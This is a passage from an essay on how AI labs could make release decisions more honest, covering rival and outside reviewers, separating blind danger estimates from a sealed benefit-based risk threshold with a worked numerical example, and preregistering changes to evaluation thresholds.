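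Elon Musk has suggested that competitors review each other's models for a week or two before release, because they have an incentive to keep one another honest. A rival would look hard for faults, but it might also exaggerate them to delay a competitor, or understate faults that its own models share. A rival lab is also as likely as any to believe in AI's benefits. To get a wider range of views, a lab could add reviewers from outside AI, such as virologists who doubt that models help much and security engineers who distrust every new system. Before seeing any evidence, all reviewers could also publish how likely they think danger is and what benefits they expect. Readers could then see whether the hopeful reviewers were the ones who found the results reassuring.

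### Estimating danger and weighing benefits separately

A lab could combine several of these practices to avoid counting benefits twice. Testers would estimate the probability of danger, and a different group would work out how much danger the benefits could justify.

Before the test results arrive, the benefits group estimates what this release would add over the next three months, what a catastrophe would destroy and how much of the danger a delay would remove. Suppose it sets the tolerated probability, p*, at 0.4%. It gives this figure and its reasoning to an outside reviewer, who keeps them sealed.

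The testers don't see the figure or the planned launch date. They write down the scores they would expect from a dangerous model and from a harmless one, then grade the answers without knowing which model produced them. Each tester separately estimates the probability of catastrophe, so that nobody defers to the most senior person. Five testers give 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.6% and 1.5%.

The reviewer now opens the sealed figure. The middle estimate, 0.3%, would allow the release, but the average, 0.54%, would not, so the lab needs to have chosen beforehand how to combine the estimates. The average is better if each tester is equally likely to be right, because it gives proper weight to the chance that the most worried tester is right. Using the average, the lab holds the model back and works on its safeguards.

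Executives could still overrule the result, but they would have to explain in writing why they accept a 0.54% risk. They could not ask the testers to keep reviewing the estimate until it fell. If new evidence changed an estimate, the lab would record the old figure, the new one and the reason.

Nobody seems to have tried the whole procedure on an AI model, and it has several weak points. Testers can't forget that their company hopes to cure cancer, so the procedure only removes reminders of the benefits and hides the limit from them. They also make small value judgements whenever they grade a doubtful answer. The benefits group could inflate its figures, though outsiders could dispute them.

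The numbers may also be too imprecise to base the decision on. Barrett and colleagues examined one fragment of a safety case, with seven independent parts that must all hold. They calculated that a lab would need 99.3% confidence in each part to be 95% confident in the fragment. If the limit on the chance of any part failing were 0.4%, the lab would need more than 99.9% confidence in each. Few testers can tell 99.9% from 99%, so a lab might do better to use broad ranges and treat any range that crosses the limit as a reason to wait.

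Separation can also go too far. In its 1983 report *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, the American National Research Council examined how government agencies regulate toxic chemicals. It recommended a clear distinction between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it, but advised against putting the two jobs in separate organisations. Assessors need to know which questions the decision depends on. In a lab, assessors and decision-makers could agree on those questions at the start and stop talking about the model once testing begins.

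### When the rules go out of date

A serious drawback of fixed rules in AI is that the tests behind them can become useless within months. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests that once ruled out danger. A lab that had promised in 2024 to treat any pass as dangerous might now be holding back harmless models, and if it had instead promised to treat any fail as safe, it might miss a danger that nobody had thought to test for. Anthropic gave up preset tests partly because it wanted to judge all the evidence together.

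When a medical trial runs into something unexpected, researchers can amend the plan, but they are supposed to record the change and the reason before they know how it affects the result. An AI lab could do the same by publishing each change to a threshold, with its date and a justification, before testing the next model. It could also apply both the old and the new rule to the next set of results. Readers could then see whether a change like Anthropic's looser limit in the virus trial had changed the outcome.

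A log of this kind would also show whether most changes made release easier, which no single change can reveal. It would be less useful if the lab could already roughly predict the next result when it made a change. Labs test early versions of a model throughout training, so a team could revise a threshold "before the test" after seeing months of informal scores. To prevent this, the lab would have to fix its rules before training starts. If it had to change them later, it could give an outside reviewer every score its staff had already seen.
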